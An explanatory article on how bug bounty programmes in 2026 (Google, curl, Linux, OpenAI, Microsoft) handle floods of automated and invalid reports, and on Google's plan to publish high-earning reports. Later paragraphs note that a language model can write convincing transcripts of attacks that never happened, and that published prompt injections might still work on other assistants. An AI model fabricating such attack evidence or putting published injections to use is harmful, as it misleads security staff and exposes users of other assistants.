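On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software until the end of the year. It blamed a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already ended their bounty in January because of false reports.

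Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described a somewhat different problem in May. He called the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", largely because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. Many of those reports may have been correct. Asking for better evidence would discourage reports of invented flaws, but it would not stop duplicate reports of real ones.

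Some companies have changed their rewards to favour better reports. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google overhauled its Android and Chrome bounties in spring 2026 to put quality and real-world impact ahead of volume, and raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. OpenAI's 15% bonus for high-quality reports has a similar effect, although Clubic says OpenAI did not explicitly present its changes as a response to AI-written submissions.

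Google's October pause did not apply to its AI bounty, but false reports could take especially long to check there. Attacks that work only sometimes are hard to rule out, and a language model can easily write a convincing transcript of one that never happened. Microsoft asks researchers who report Copilot flaws to include the conversation's ID, which should help its staff check the transcript against its records.

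### Publishing the reports that earn most

Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted to the Google & Alphabet bounty on or after December 1, 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will publish each report at least 30 days after fixing the flaw and at least seven days after telling the researcher about the reward. It will exclude reports from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. Researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits before publication. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027.

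Google did not specify in its announcement whether the automatic publication policy covers its separate AI programme. If it does, outsiders could learn a good deal about successful prompt injections, because one that hijacks a victim's account can earn $20,000, which is above the publication threshold. They would learn much less about model theft, since a $5,000 award for it would stay below the threshold even if Google's AI bonuses raised it by half, to $7,500.

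The 30-day wait may also protect people less from prompt injection than from ordinary flaws. Google can close the route through which its own assistant leaked data, but the published text might still work on another company's assistant.
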